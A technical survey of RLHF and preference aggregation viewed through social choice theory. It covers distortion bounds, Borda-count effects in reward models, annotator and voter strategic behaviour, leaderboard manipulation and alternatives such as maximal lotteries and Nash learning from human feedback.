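RLHF penalises departures from the original language model. Gölz and colleagues study a fixed limit on the departure instead, and show that the two are equivalent: every system trained with a penalty is also the best one, by the learned rewards, within some limit. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all outputs of

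(new probability) × log(new probability / old probability)

If the original model produces two outputs equally often, a trained model that always produces the first has a KL divergence from the original of log 2, about 0.69. If the trained model instead spends half its time producing an output that the original produced one time in a million, the divergence is about 6.2. A limit on this divergence, called a KL constraint, therefore makes it hard to make outputs common if the original model almost never produced them. Under this constraint, distortion compares the trained model with the best model that the same limit allows.

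The limit can make RLHF's loss grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues' three-option case looks like this at β = 5:

| People | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

A beats B in 71% of their head-to-head comparisons, but B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C only 3.2% of the time. If C comes up 150 times as often as A or B, nearly all the information about A and B comes from their comparisons with C, so the reward model ranks B above A.

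This mistake does no harm without a KL constraint, because C has the highest reward as well as the highest average utility. But suppose the original model produces A and B about equally often and C almost never, and the KL divergence is limited to 1. The limit keeps C rare, so RLHF moves almost all the probability to B, for an average utility of about 0.03. A system that produced A would achieve 0.194, or 6.5 times as much.

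When β = 10 and A is worth 1/β = 0.1 to the majority, this ratio rises to 500. The majority chooses C over either A or B almost every time, so comparisons with C give A almost no advantage over B. A minority of 0.02% is then enough to put B ahead, even though B's average utility is only 0.0002. As β grows, the minority needed shrinks in proportion to e^(−β), while A's average utility falls only in proportion to 1/β.

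The example depends on a large mismatch between the comparisons and the original model. At β = 10, C has to appear in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as A or B. But the original model must produce C extremely rarely, since otherwise RLHF could promote C within the limit. In the general proof, C's probability at β = 5 is below 10^(−128). A language model can give a particular long text a probability that small, but annotators comparing the model's outputs would then almost never see that text, while the example needs it in almost every pair.

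Gölz and colleagues don't determine how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the compared outputs come from the original model, though the Borda count's lower bound of 3.48 at β = 5 still applies. If the two outputs in a pair aren't independent draws, a case covered in the next section, the distortion can be unbounded. Nash learning from human feedback, described in a later section, achieves the best possible guarantee of 2.53 in all these settings.

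### How relevant are the worst cases?

We can't infer from these bounds how much a typical training run loses, because the examples use populations in which important comparisons are almost exactly tied, so a tiny difference decides the result. At the other extreme, if people's deviations from the average utilities are independent and identically distributed, the Borda count picks the best option given enough data, whatever the value of β.

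A high ratio can also correspond to a small loss. In the example with 100 options, the best option has 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but the difference is only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same construction can produce a larger loss, 0.21, at a lower ratio, 2.0. This happens if 41.6% of people value A at 1 and the rest value the other options at 0.35. Comparisons again split almost evenly, and the loss is close to the largest possible in this construction at β = 5.

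On the other hand, mistakes may reveal less than the model assumes. In the model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake for them, but annotators may instead make fewer mistakes when a difference is easy to see. Almost everyone will notice that an answer is full of spelling errors, while many will miss an incorrect drug dose, which matters far more. The pairwise shares would then mostly reflect how visible a difference is, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

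The model also treats each prompt separately and gives every output its own reward, so it leaves out errors that arise when outputs share features. Limited data can add a further loss, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n annotators and is larger if some outputs rarely appear in the comparisons.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes a similar point about universal guarantees. They can be too pessimistic, ruling out methods that work well on realistic data, and too optimistic if conditions change or people act strategically. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the loss arises between particular people or groups, which a single ratio for the whole population doesn't show. The title of Haghtalab's 2026 follow-up with Oko, Ulichney and Bao calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which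 suggests a milder verdict than the first paper's.

### An experiment with conflicting labels

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model learns from labels that follow two different standards. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others are about harmlessness. Each entry contains a conversation, two possible final answers from an AI assistant, and a label for the better one.

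In the original data, people wrote most of the prompts in the harmlessness half to provoke harmful answers, so a model can guess from the prompt which standard applies. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as researchers and annotators agreed when Anthropic collected the data.

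They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, and tested them on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one:

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with human helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
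| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness labels was safe but no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer. The model trained on both sets of labels did this almost as well as the model trained only on helpfulness labels, but it scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, under which a harmful answer can get a high combined score by being much more helpful than a refusal.

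That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared learned rewards with Borda scores only on their artificial data, and many other ways of combining the two standards would also produce a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%. The experiment also didn't measure utility, so it can't show how much average utility the combined model loses. It shows that conflicting labels can make a reward model favour harmful answers, although the conflict came from an AI's relabelling rather than from people who disagreed. It tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

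### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range represents how the score varies with hidden context, such as the standard used for a label. It doesn't represent uncertainty from limited data, so more data won't necessarily narrow it.

In one version, the scores of output x follow a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x), and the model learns both. The chance that a random score for x exceeds a random score for y is

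Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If annotators chose x, the loss is minus the logarithm of this chance. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people will choose x. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. The loss again depends on the chance that a random score for x exceeds one for y, with ties counting half.

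To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = (variance of the mean scores across outputs) / (that variance + the average variance within an output's range)

An r² of 1 means that the outputs explain all the variation in scores, and lower values mean that hidden context explains more of it. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. With the ten-score version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict without information about which label followed which standard. But their values for the same data differ so much that a single r² is hard to interpret without another dataset for comparison.

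Learning a range of scores made the reward model safer only when it judged each answer by a cautious quantile, the score that the answer exceeds with 99% probability. Using mean scores, the normal version ranked the harmful answer higher in 30.5% of pairs and the ten-score version in 32.1%, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The cautious quantile is about −1.5 for the harmful answer and −0.2 for the safe one, so the safe answer ranks higher despite its lower mean.

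With this rule, the normal version's rate fell to 20.3%, and its agreement with the helpfulness labels fell from 68.4% to 66.4%. The ten-score version's rate fell to 13.4%, while its agreement stayed at 66.2%.

Caution makes sense when the disagreement is about harm. But in the Pell Grant example, it could hurt the students who need the information, because an answer that is very useful to a few people and slightly annoying to the rest also has a wide range of scores. Unlike average utility, a cautious rule ignores how much the minority gains.

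### Experiments with people who disagree

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion with real ratings. Their premise is that a system that knows something about its users can give different groups different outputs. Their method trains one system for several, possibly overlapping, groups from one comparison per person. It aims for an output, or a random mix of outputs, that no fixed alternative beats by much in comparisons within any group.

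For each group, the worst-case guarantee is the same a/b as before, but it improves if the group's members agree. Let R be the average utility if every member received their own favourite output, minus the average utility of the best fixed choice for the whole group. If no fixed alternative beats the system's output within the group, the loss is at most (a/b − 1)R, or 1.53R at β = 5. In the example with 100 options, R is 0.04, so the loss is at most 0.061, and the actual loss is 0.060. If all members of a group have the same favourite, R is zero and so is the loss.

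In the main experiment, people rated four coffees. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure the results. Under Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same random mix, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning it got 78% of the average utility its own best fixed choice would have provided. With the new method, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, so it got 93%.

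These losses are much smaller than the worst-case bounds for reliable choosers, but they come from simulated choices among only four options. A parallel study used six answers to one question, which is closer to how developers train chatbots, but a language model generated the ratings.

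## What happens when options are added or people misreport?

Adding an option that almost nobody wants can change the Borda winner. Voters can also change it by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last, even if they prefer that rival to other options. Similar problems arise in reward models, whose rankings depend on which outputs people compare and how often, and in public leaderboards that rank AI models.

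### Two extra candidates on a line

Suppose 11 voters stand at the points 0, 1, …, 10 on a line and prefer candidates who are closer to them. Candidate A is at 5.25 and B is at 6.25. The six voters from 0 to 5 prefer A, so A wins by 6 to 5. Then C enters at 8.25 and D at 10.25:

| Votes for | against A | against B | against C | against D | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
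| B | 5 | – | 8 | 9 | **22** |
| C | 4 | 3 | – | 10 | 17 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 6 |

B now wins by one point, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and A still beats every rival head to head. The voter at 7 ranks C between B and A, and the voter at 8 ranks D between them, so B gains a point on A from each of these two ballots. A gains no points on B from the other ballots, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C and D.

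B's supporters could therefore win by persuading C and D to stand, without persuading a single voter. Voting theorists call this strategic nomination.

### Clones

The easiest candidates to add are clones, near-identical options that every voter ranks next to each other. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B. B's party adds a second candidate, B′, whom everyone ranks just below B. Per 100 voters, A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, so B wins.

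If a share p of voters prefer A and the party adds k such clones, B overtakes A when

k + 1 > p/(1 − p)

Under the Borda count, one clone of the minority's option is enough to defeat a 60% majority, and nine are enough to defeat a 90% majority. Under plurality, a clone tends to hurt its own side because it takes first-place votes from the original option.

This works only if voters agree on which clone is best. If they rank B and B′ in random order, the two get 90 points each and A still wins with 120. A party that uses clones therefore needs the extra candidates to be slightly but clearly worse than its main one.

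A rule is independent of clones if adding them never changes which group of clones wins, or whether an option outside the group wins. The Borda count does not meet this condition. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) credit Tideman (1987) with introducing it.

### Burying a rival

Voters can also produce a different winner without any new candidates. Burying means ranking a strong rival last, below options that one actually likes less. Suppose nine voters have these true preferences:

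| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | A | C |
| 1 | C | A | B |

If some voters bury the candidate they truly rank second, the Borda totals change as follows:

| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | **13** | 12 | 2 |
| B's four supporters bury A | 9 | **12** | 6 |
| A's and B's supporters bury each other's favourite | 9 | 8 | **10** |

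B's supporters gain by burying A, and two of the four would be enough. But if all eight supporters of A and B bury the other group's candidate, C wins, although eight of the nine voters truly rank C last. C is a Condorcet loser on the true preferences, but the Borda count's guarantee against electing one applies only to the submitted ballots. On those ballots, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so majority rule would elect C too.

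### No reasonable rule removes the incentive

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Suppose a rule accepts every possible set of rankings, picks one winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one particular voter.

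Because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, manipulability alone is no reason to replace the Borda count with another non-dictatorial rule. The theorem doesn't cover how often lying helps a voter or how much the voter must know to do it successfully, and the Borda count does rather badly on both. A voter only has to know who the main rival is. Burying that rival, by moving it from second place to last, lowers its score by m − 2 points, or eight points with ten options. Under plurality, burying has no effect because only first places count, though a voter may still gain by abandoning a favourite who has no chance.

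### What happened in real elections

Voters at the French Academy learned to manipulate the count, which helped lead the Academy to abandon it. Borda responded, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

The Pacific state of Kiribati used a Borda count from 1979 to 2002 to select candidates for its presidential elections. Voters ranked four candidates, regardless of how many were standing. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reilly (2002) documented strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati and found that both worked. Reilly and, later, Fraenkel and Grofman found the same strategies in Nauru, where they seemed far less effective.

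Nauru's Dowdall points are a plausible reason. A favourite with more than two thirds of the first places wins under Dowdall, however many clones its rivals add. In the nine-voter example, B's supporters can still win by burying A. But if A's and B's supporters all bury each other's favourite, the Dowdall totals are 5.83 for A, 5.67 for B and 5 for C, so C, the weak candidate, doesn't win. Two small countries with different political systems are limited evidence, though, and there is little research on Nauru's elections.

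In Slovenia, only about 42% of voters in the Borda elections rank a second choice. A voter who ranks only a favourite gives no points to the other candidates, so the election becomes something between a Borda count and a plurality vote. Some of these voters may be acting tactically, and others may have no second choice.

### Adding options to training data

Reward models have a counterpart to nomination, which is the choice of outputs that annotators compare. The equivalence between reward models and the Borda count assumed that every pair comes up equally often. Suppose instead that developers draw both outputs in a pair independently, and that output y has frequency μ(y). The pair of a and c then has a weight proportional to μ(a)μ(c) in the Bradley–Terry loss. After dividing by μ(a), the earlier condition for the best fit becomes

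sum over c of μ(c) σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of μ(c) p(a, c)

As before, an output's comparison with itself counts as one half, and outputs have the same order by reward as by the right side. The right side is now a μ-weighted Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers a to an output drawn with frequencies μ.

In the three-option example used throughout, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. If C has frequency μ(C), the scores differ by

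score(A) − score(B) = 0.1 × (μ(A) + μ(B)) − 0.3 × μ(C) = 0.1 − 0.4 × μ(C)

B therefore leads only if C makes up more than a quarter of the draws. B came first in the earlier calculations because the options were equally frequent, so C made up a third of the draws. If C makes up only a tenth, A leads. C doesn't win in either case, but its frequency determines whether A or B does.

Adding exact copies of an option has the same effect as changing how often each option is drawn. If developers draw equally from A, B, C and a copy of B, C makes up a quarter of the draws, and A and B tie. With a second copy of B, A wins. Copying B hurts B here because people split evenly between B and its copies, whereas everyone ranked the party's clone below the original.

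The outputs usually come from a language model, so μ reflects how often that model produces each one. If developers collect new comparisons from a later version of the model, the reward model's ranking can change even if people's preferences haven't.

### A change of two percentage points

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that DPO depends on sampling in the same way. With enough data, it favours the output with the highest μ-weighted Borda score. In one of their examples, two equally large groups have these utilities and make noisy Bradley–Terry choices:

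| People | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

B has the highest average utility and wins 50.2% of its comparisons with A. But A wins 57% of its comparisons against C, while B wins only 52% against C. If A and B come up equally often, raising C's frequency from 2% to 4% changes the option DPO ranks first from B to A, with the switch at about 3.7%. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the switch happens even when we know every pairwise win rate exactly.

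The favourite also depends on how noisy people's choices are. With equal frequencies, DPO favours A, but it favours B if a given difference in utility has half as much influence on people's choices.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republican-leaning, Democratic-leaning and other respondents, using a model of how often people choose each answer. When all answers were sampled equally often, the Borda count put "not too likely" first, while average utility put "not at all likely" first. Shifting a fifth of the sampling frequency between answers changed the Borda winner. Such reversals can therefore occur with realistic patterns of disagreement, but respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing an answer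 for everyone.

### When outputs face different opponents

When the two outputs in each comparison are drawn independently, all outputs face the same mix of opponents. They may not if some pairs come up more often than the outputs' separate frequencies imply. The left side of the equation is then a different function for each output, and the rewards need not follow any common Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded in this case, however noisy people's choices are.

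A long chain of comparisons, with invented numbers, shows how a poor output can come out on top. Suppose people almost never compare outputs that aren't neighbours in the chain. The fit then matches the share for each neighbouring pair, and the reward differences add up along the chain. The first output, X, is worth 1 to everyone. All the others belong to three kinds, P, Q and R, and three equally large groups value them as follows:

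| People | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Utility of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One third | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

At β = 5 (the reliability of people's choices, as in the previous section), P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each in 50.5% of comparisons. X beats any of them 98.8% of the time, so the output next to X has a reward 4.4 points lower. But if the chain continues R, Q, P, R, Q, P and so on, each output narrowly beats the one before it, and the reward rises by 0.018 each time. After about 240 steps, the reward exceeds X's. The last output gets the highest reward, although its average utility is a tenth of X's. With smaller utilities and a longer chain, the ratio of X's average utility to the last output's can be made as large as we like.

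If everyone had the same utilities, the chain would be harmless, because the Bradley–Terry model would correctly account for each opponent's strength. Real data are unlikely to form such a chain, but comparisons do come in clusters. For example, annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and leaderboards often match models of similar strength.

### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an output very similar to an existing one hardly changes the learned rewards. They proved that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, lacks this property even if we know every pairwise share.

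Their alternative weights each output by how distinctive it is. It treats all possible outputs as points in a space where similar ones lie close together. An output's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other output in the data. The comparison of x and y counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

For example, suppose three outputs are at corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third output and its copy share the remaining 0.42. If each person also values similar outputs similarly, a close enough copy has almost no effect on the rewards.

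The new rewards still follow a weighted Borda score, but the weights now come from the space of possible outputs instead of the frequencies in the data. In the example with A, B and C, B still wins if C occupies more than a quarter of the space. The method protects against accidental duplication, but someone has to choose the space and the measure of similarity. An odd output that few people would want may also get a large weight because nothing else resembles it.

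Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions about art had the highest after near-copies were added. With the weighted fit, the averages for the three topics barely changed. The experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators. Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary answers might be more balanced and that nobody has yet measured how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

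### Annotators who gain by misreporting

Annotators can bury an output just as voters can bury a candidate. In the example with A, B and C drawn equally often, 60% of people rank the options A, B, C, but the reward model ranks B first. If more than a sixth of that 60% choose C whenever they compare it with B, B's share against C falls below 0.8 and A overtakes B. They don't have to lie about A. Here the lie raises the winner's average utility from 2.8 to 6, but burying can just as easily lower it.

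One annotator among thousands has little influence on such shares. A single person can have much more influence if developers fit separate rewards for each annotator and add them up, as some proposals for handling disagreement do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two annotators, here called Ann and Ben:

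| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true values | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true values | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | **1** | 0.75 |
| Ann's false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | **0.75** |

Option A has a feature that Ben likes and Ann doesn't care about. If Ann answers as though she disliked it, the system chooses B, so she gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, for one method of this kind, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case eliminate nearly all of the achievable average utility by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

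Making the method strategyproof can also lower average utility. With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average utility in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof treats the method as a voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the method must either follow one annotator or choose between two fixed outputs, which everyone may find almost worthless. For example, suppose each of ten annotators values a different output at 1 and the other nine annotators' favourites at 0, while everyone values a compromise at 0.99. Following one annotator gives an average utility of 0.1, and choosing that annotator at random doesn't improve it.

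### Taking the median

In some cases, using the median keeps people from gaining by exaggerating. Suppose three people want an answer to be 2, 3 and 7 paragraphs long. The mean is 4, and the third person can raise it to 7 by asking for 16. The median stays at 3 however much that person exaggerates.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to linear rewards. They fit a reward for each annotator and take the median weight on each feature. To allow for estimation error, they choose the system that does best under the least favourable plausible weights. An annotator can then gain only a little by lying. If the comparisons cover the possible outputs well, that gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

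To escape the 1/k limit, they assume that a system can produce any combination of average feature values within certain ranges. Each feature then becomes a separate question, as if making an answer clearer never made it longer. The guaranteed limit on the loss of average utility is roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term is small only if annotators far outnumber features, and the second only if each annotator makes a very large number of comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is 0.1 with ten features and 1,000 annotators, but each annotator would have to make a billion comparisons to bring the second down to 0.1. The two terms give an upper limit, so the method may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is of little practical use at that scale.

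The limit also relies on the median being close to the mean when there are many annotators, which isn't the case in the Pell Grant example. Four fifths of the students slightly dislike a mention of the grant, so the median weight on that feature is negative, however much the other students need the information. A median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people say they feel, even when they are telling the truth.

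### Moving up a public leaderboard

AI companies have a commercial reason to manipulate a Borda count because public leaderboards rank models by Bradley–Terry scores. Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 past votes from LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, to calculate how far someone could raise each of 55 models.

For strategic nomination, they added up to ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most, assuming that the copies would perform exactly like the original. Copying a model helps the target if the target beats that model more often than the target's rivals do. The copies usually raised the target by one to seven places, and the largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth.

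Similar effects may already occur without manipulation. Including or excluding the models of one company or family moved other models by up to four places relative to the rest. Removing an equal number of random votes also changed the ranking, so having fewer votes explains some of this movement, but not all of it.

Strategic voting also raised models in the ranking. The simplest method is to vote for the target model whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models, which is a form of burying. With up to 10,000 added votes, this raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method, which recalculated the ranking to choose each vote, raised them by up to 20 places. Gains of two or three places required fewer than 2,000 votes.

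A manipulator can even raise a model's rank without casting a dishonest vote, by asking questions that favor that model. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the added prompts were all in Hungarian. Combining such prompts with added copies raised one model by 45 places, although only nine models rose more than ten places.

Fleisig and colleagues did not test these attacks on a live site. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so an attack that used 10% of the votes would need more than 500,000 on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million. Strategic voters would also have to recognise the anonymous models. In tests where a quarter of the answers came from the target model, the best detection methods were right more than 80% of the time when they attributed an answer to the target for most openly available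 models, but only 40–50% of the time for proprietary ones.

### A harmonic remedy and its costs

As a defence against added copies, Fleisig and colleagues propose a method inspired by Nauru's Dowdall rule. Head-to-head votes aren't enough for a true Dowdall count, so their method ranks the models by head-to-head results, weights each win by 1/r, where r is the winning model's rank, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins. They also tried mixtures of these harmonic weights with the usual equal weights:

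| Share of harmonic weighting | Largest gain from added copies | Average of the models' best gains | Pairs of models whose order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0% |
| 25% | 14 | 2.74 | 0.35% |
| 50% | 10 | 2.63 | 1.3% |
| 75% | 8 | 2.81 | 2.7% |
| 100% | 12 | 4.39 | 7.4% |

The last column, calculated from the rank correlations they report, compares each new ranking with the original before anyone adds copies. They prefer the 75% mixture, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly increases the average gain and reverses about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models. The 50% mixture reduces both the largest and the average gain and reverses only about 20 pairs, so it may be the better choice for a site that needs to limit small manipulations as well as large ones. Full harmonic weighting greatly increases the average gain.

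The weights also favour models that are already ahead. Under full harmonic weighting, a win by the top model counts ten times as much as a win by the tenth, even if the voters were equally sure of their choices. Fleisig and colleagues leave the method's effect on other kinds of manipulation to future work. They suggest countering strategic voting by verifying voters and looking for accounts whose votes consistently help one model, and countering strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Equal group weights would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking, but the site would then have to decide how much weight Hungarian prompts should get.

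## What are the alternatives, and what do they cost?

Developers can move away from the Borda count by combining the same comparisons under another rule, recording who made each comparison, or asking people how much better one output is than another. Some proposed changes are smaller than they look. Methods that use clone-robust or harmonic weights still fit a Bradley–Terry model, and distributional preference learning fits a range of scores to the same labels. Shirali and colleagues point out that identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, uses the Borda score as its objective.

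### Copeland and maximin

Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 rank three outputs A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. Then 65 people prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle. B wins the Borda count with 110 points, against 105 for A and 85 for C.

The Copeland rule counts the majority contests each option wins. Here each option wins one, so all three tie. Maximin picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is best. A's worst share is 40%, B's is 35% and C's is 25%, so A wins.

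Both rules always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Developers can get the Copeland ranking by fitting a reward model to majority labels, but this needs extra labels and discards the size of each majority. Adding a near-copy of an output can also change the result. If we add an output that everyone ranks just below B, then A and B each win two contests and C wins only one, so C is no longer tied with them.

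Maximin has the worse flaw of sometimes electing a Condorcet loser, an output that loses every head-to-head contest. Suppose a third of people rank A > B > C, a third rank B > C > A, and a third rank C > A > B. In each group, 49% put a fourth output, D, above all three and 51% put it below them. D gets 49% in each of its contests, while A, B and C each get only 33% in their worst one. Maximin therefore elects D, although most people rank it last. The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser.

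### Solving a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability of being picked instead of choosing one winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, Kreweras introduced the idea and Fishburn developed it systematically. The probabilities are set so that, on average, people prefer an option drawn from the lottery to any rival at least half the time.

To find the lottery for the 100 people above, we need the margins, meaning the share who prefer one option minus the share who prefer the other. A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.50 and C beats A by 0.20. Let a, b and c be the chances of A, B and C. The lottery's average margin is

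- against A: −0.30b + 0.20c
- against B: 0.30a − 0.50c
- against C: −0.20a + 0.50b

None of these margins may be negative. Their sum, weighted by a, b and c, is zero, so if all three chances are positive, each margin must be zero. Setting the second margin to zero gives c = 0.6a, and setting the third to zero gives b = 0.4a. Since the chances add up to one, A gets 50%, B 20% and C 30%. With three options in a cycle, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two.

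The lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The result is therefore random only when majorities conflict or tie, and a minority that loses every contest has no chance of getting its preferred option.

Exact copies of an option only divide its chance among themselves. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies, however similar, can change the lottery. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so A is certain to win. We add A′, a slight rewording that 51% prefer to A but 49.9% prefer to B. The three now form a cycle with margins of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.02, and B's chance rises from zero to 83%. Making all the margins a thousand times smaller would give the same lottery.

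### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback turns the maximal lottery into a way of training language models. Developers first fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two outputs and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. It doesn't have to give each output a score, so it can represent cycles. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the preference model predicts people will prefer to an opponent's. The opponent comes from versions of the language model itself during training. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps both close to the original model. The goal is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. With one prompt, a fixed list of outputs and no penalty, that model is the maximal lottery.

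Gölz and colleagues proved that this method has a distortion of at most a/b, where a and b are the slopes of the two lines that enclose the logistic curve. The bound follows from an inequality in the section on average utility. For any outputs x and y,

b·U(x) − a·U(y) ≤ p(x, y) − 1/2

Let x be any rival and draw y from the trained model L. On average, people prefer the rival at most half the time, so the right side is at most zero, and

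U(x) ≤ (a/b) × U(L)

At β = 5, the best rival therefore has at most 2.53 times the average utility of the trained model, which matches the best possible guarantee given earlier. The Borda count's worst case is higher, between 3.48 and 6.42, because its winner is guaranteed to do well only against the average opponent. The same inequality gives a Condorcet winner a bound of 2.53. If there is no Condorcet winner and no contest is tied, the Copeland winner can lose to the best option but still beat an option that beats it. The inequality then applies twice, which gives a bound of 2.53² ≈ 6.42.

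The guarantee still holds when developers limit how far the model may move from the original, since the proof works for any rival within the limit. It also doesn't depend on how often each pair comes up. In the earlier example where RLHF wrongly moved its probability from A to B, Nash learning would use the direct comparison, which A wins 71% of the time.

But that comparison hardly ever appears in the example's data, so a preference model might get it wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue that this is a general weakness. They consider K outputs with n labels for every pair, and assume that true preferences follow a single reward. An unrestricted preference model estimates each share from that pair's n labels. A reward model can use all K − 1 comparisons that involve an output, so its errors tend to be smaller. The upper bound on the largest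 error is higher for the preference model by a factor of order √K. With 100 outputs, 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds are about 0.25 for the preference model and 0.04 for the reward model. Training can then favour outputs that the preference model overrates.

Formenti and colleagues call the argument heuristic and don't test it experimentally. It compares upper bounds, and its preference model treats each pair separately, whereas a neural network shares information between pairs. It also assumes there are no cycles, which general preference models are meant to represent. If people's preferences do form a cycle, a reward model will get some preference shares wrong however much data it has.

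### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues extended the earlier proof, showing that anonymous comparisons can't reveal average utility under any continuous model of how people choose. They also found a partial remedy that only requires knowing that two comparisons came from the same person.

Suppose that replacing output A with B raises utility by 1.5 for half the people and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest, an average gain of 0.5. With Bradley–Terry choices, B wins 59.8% of comparisons. If everyone had the same utilities, this share would imply a gain of only 0.40. The estimate is too low because the logistic curve flattens out. Shirali and colleagues correct for this with the approximation

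share preferring B ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V

where d is the average gain, V is its variance between people and σ″ measures the bend in the curve. Standard DPO leaves out the second term.

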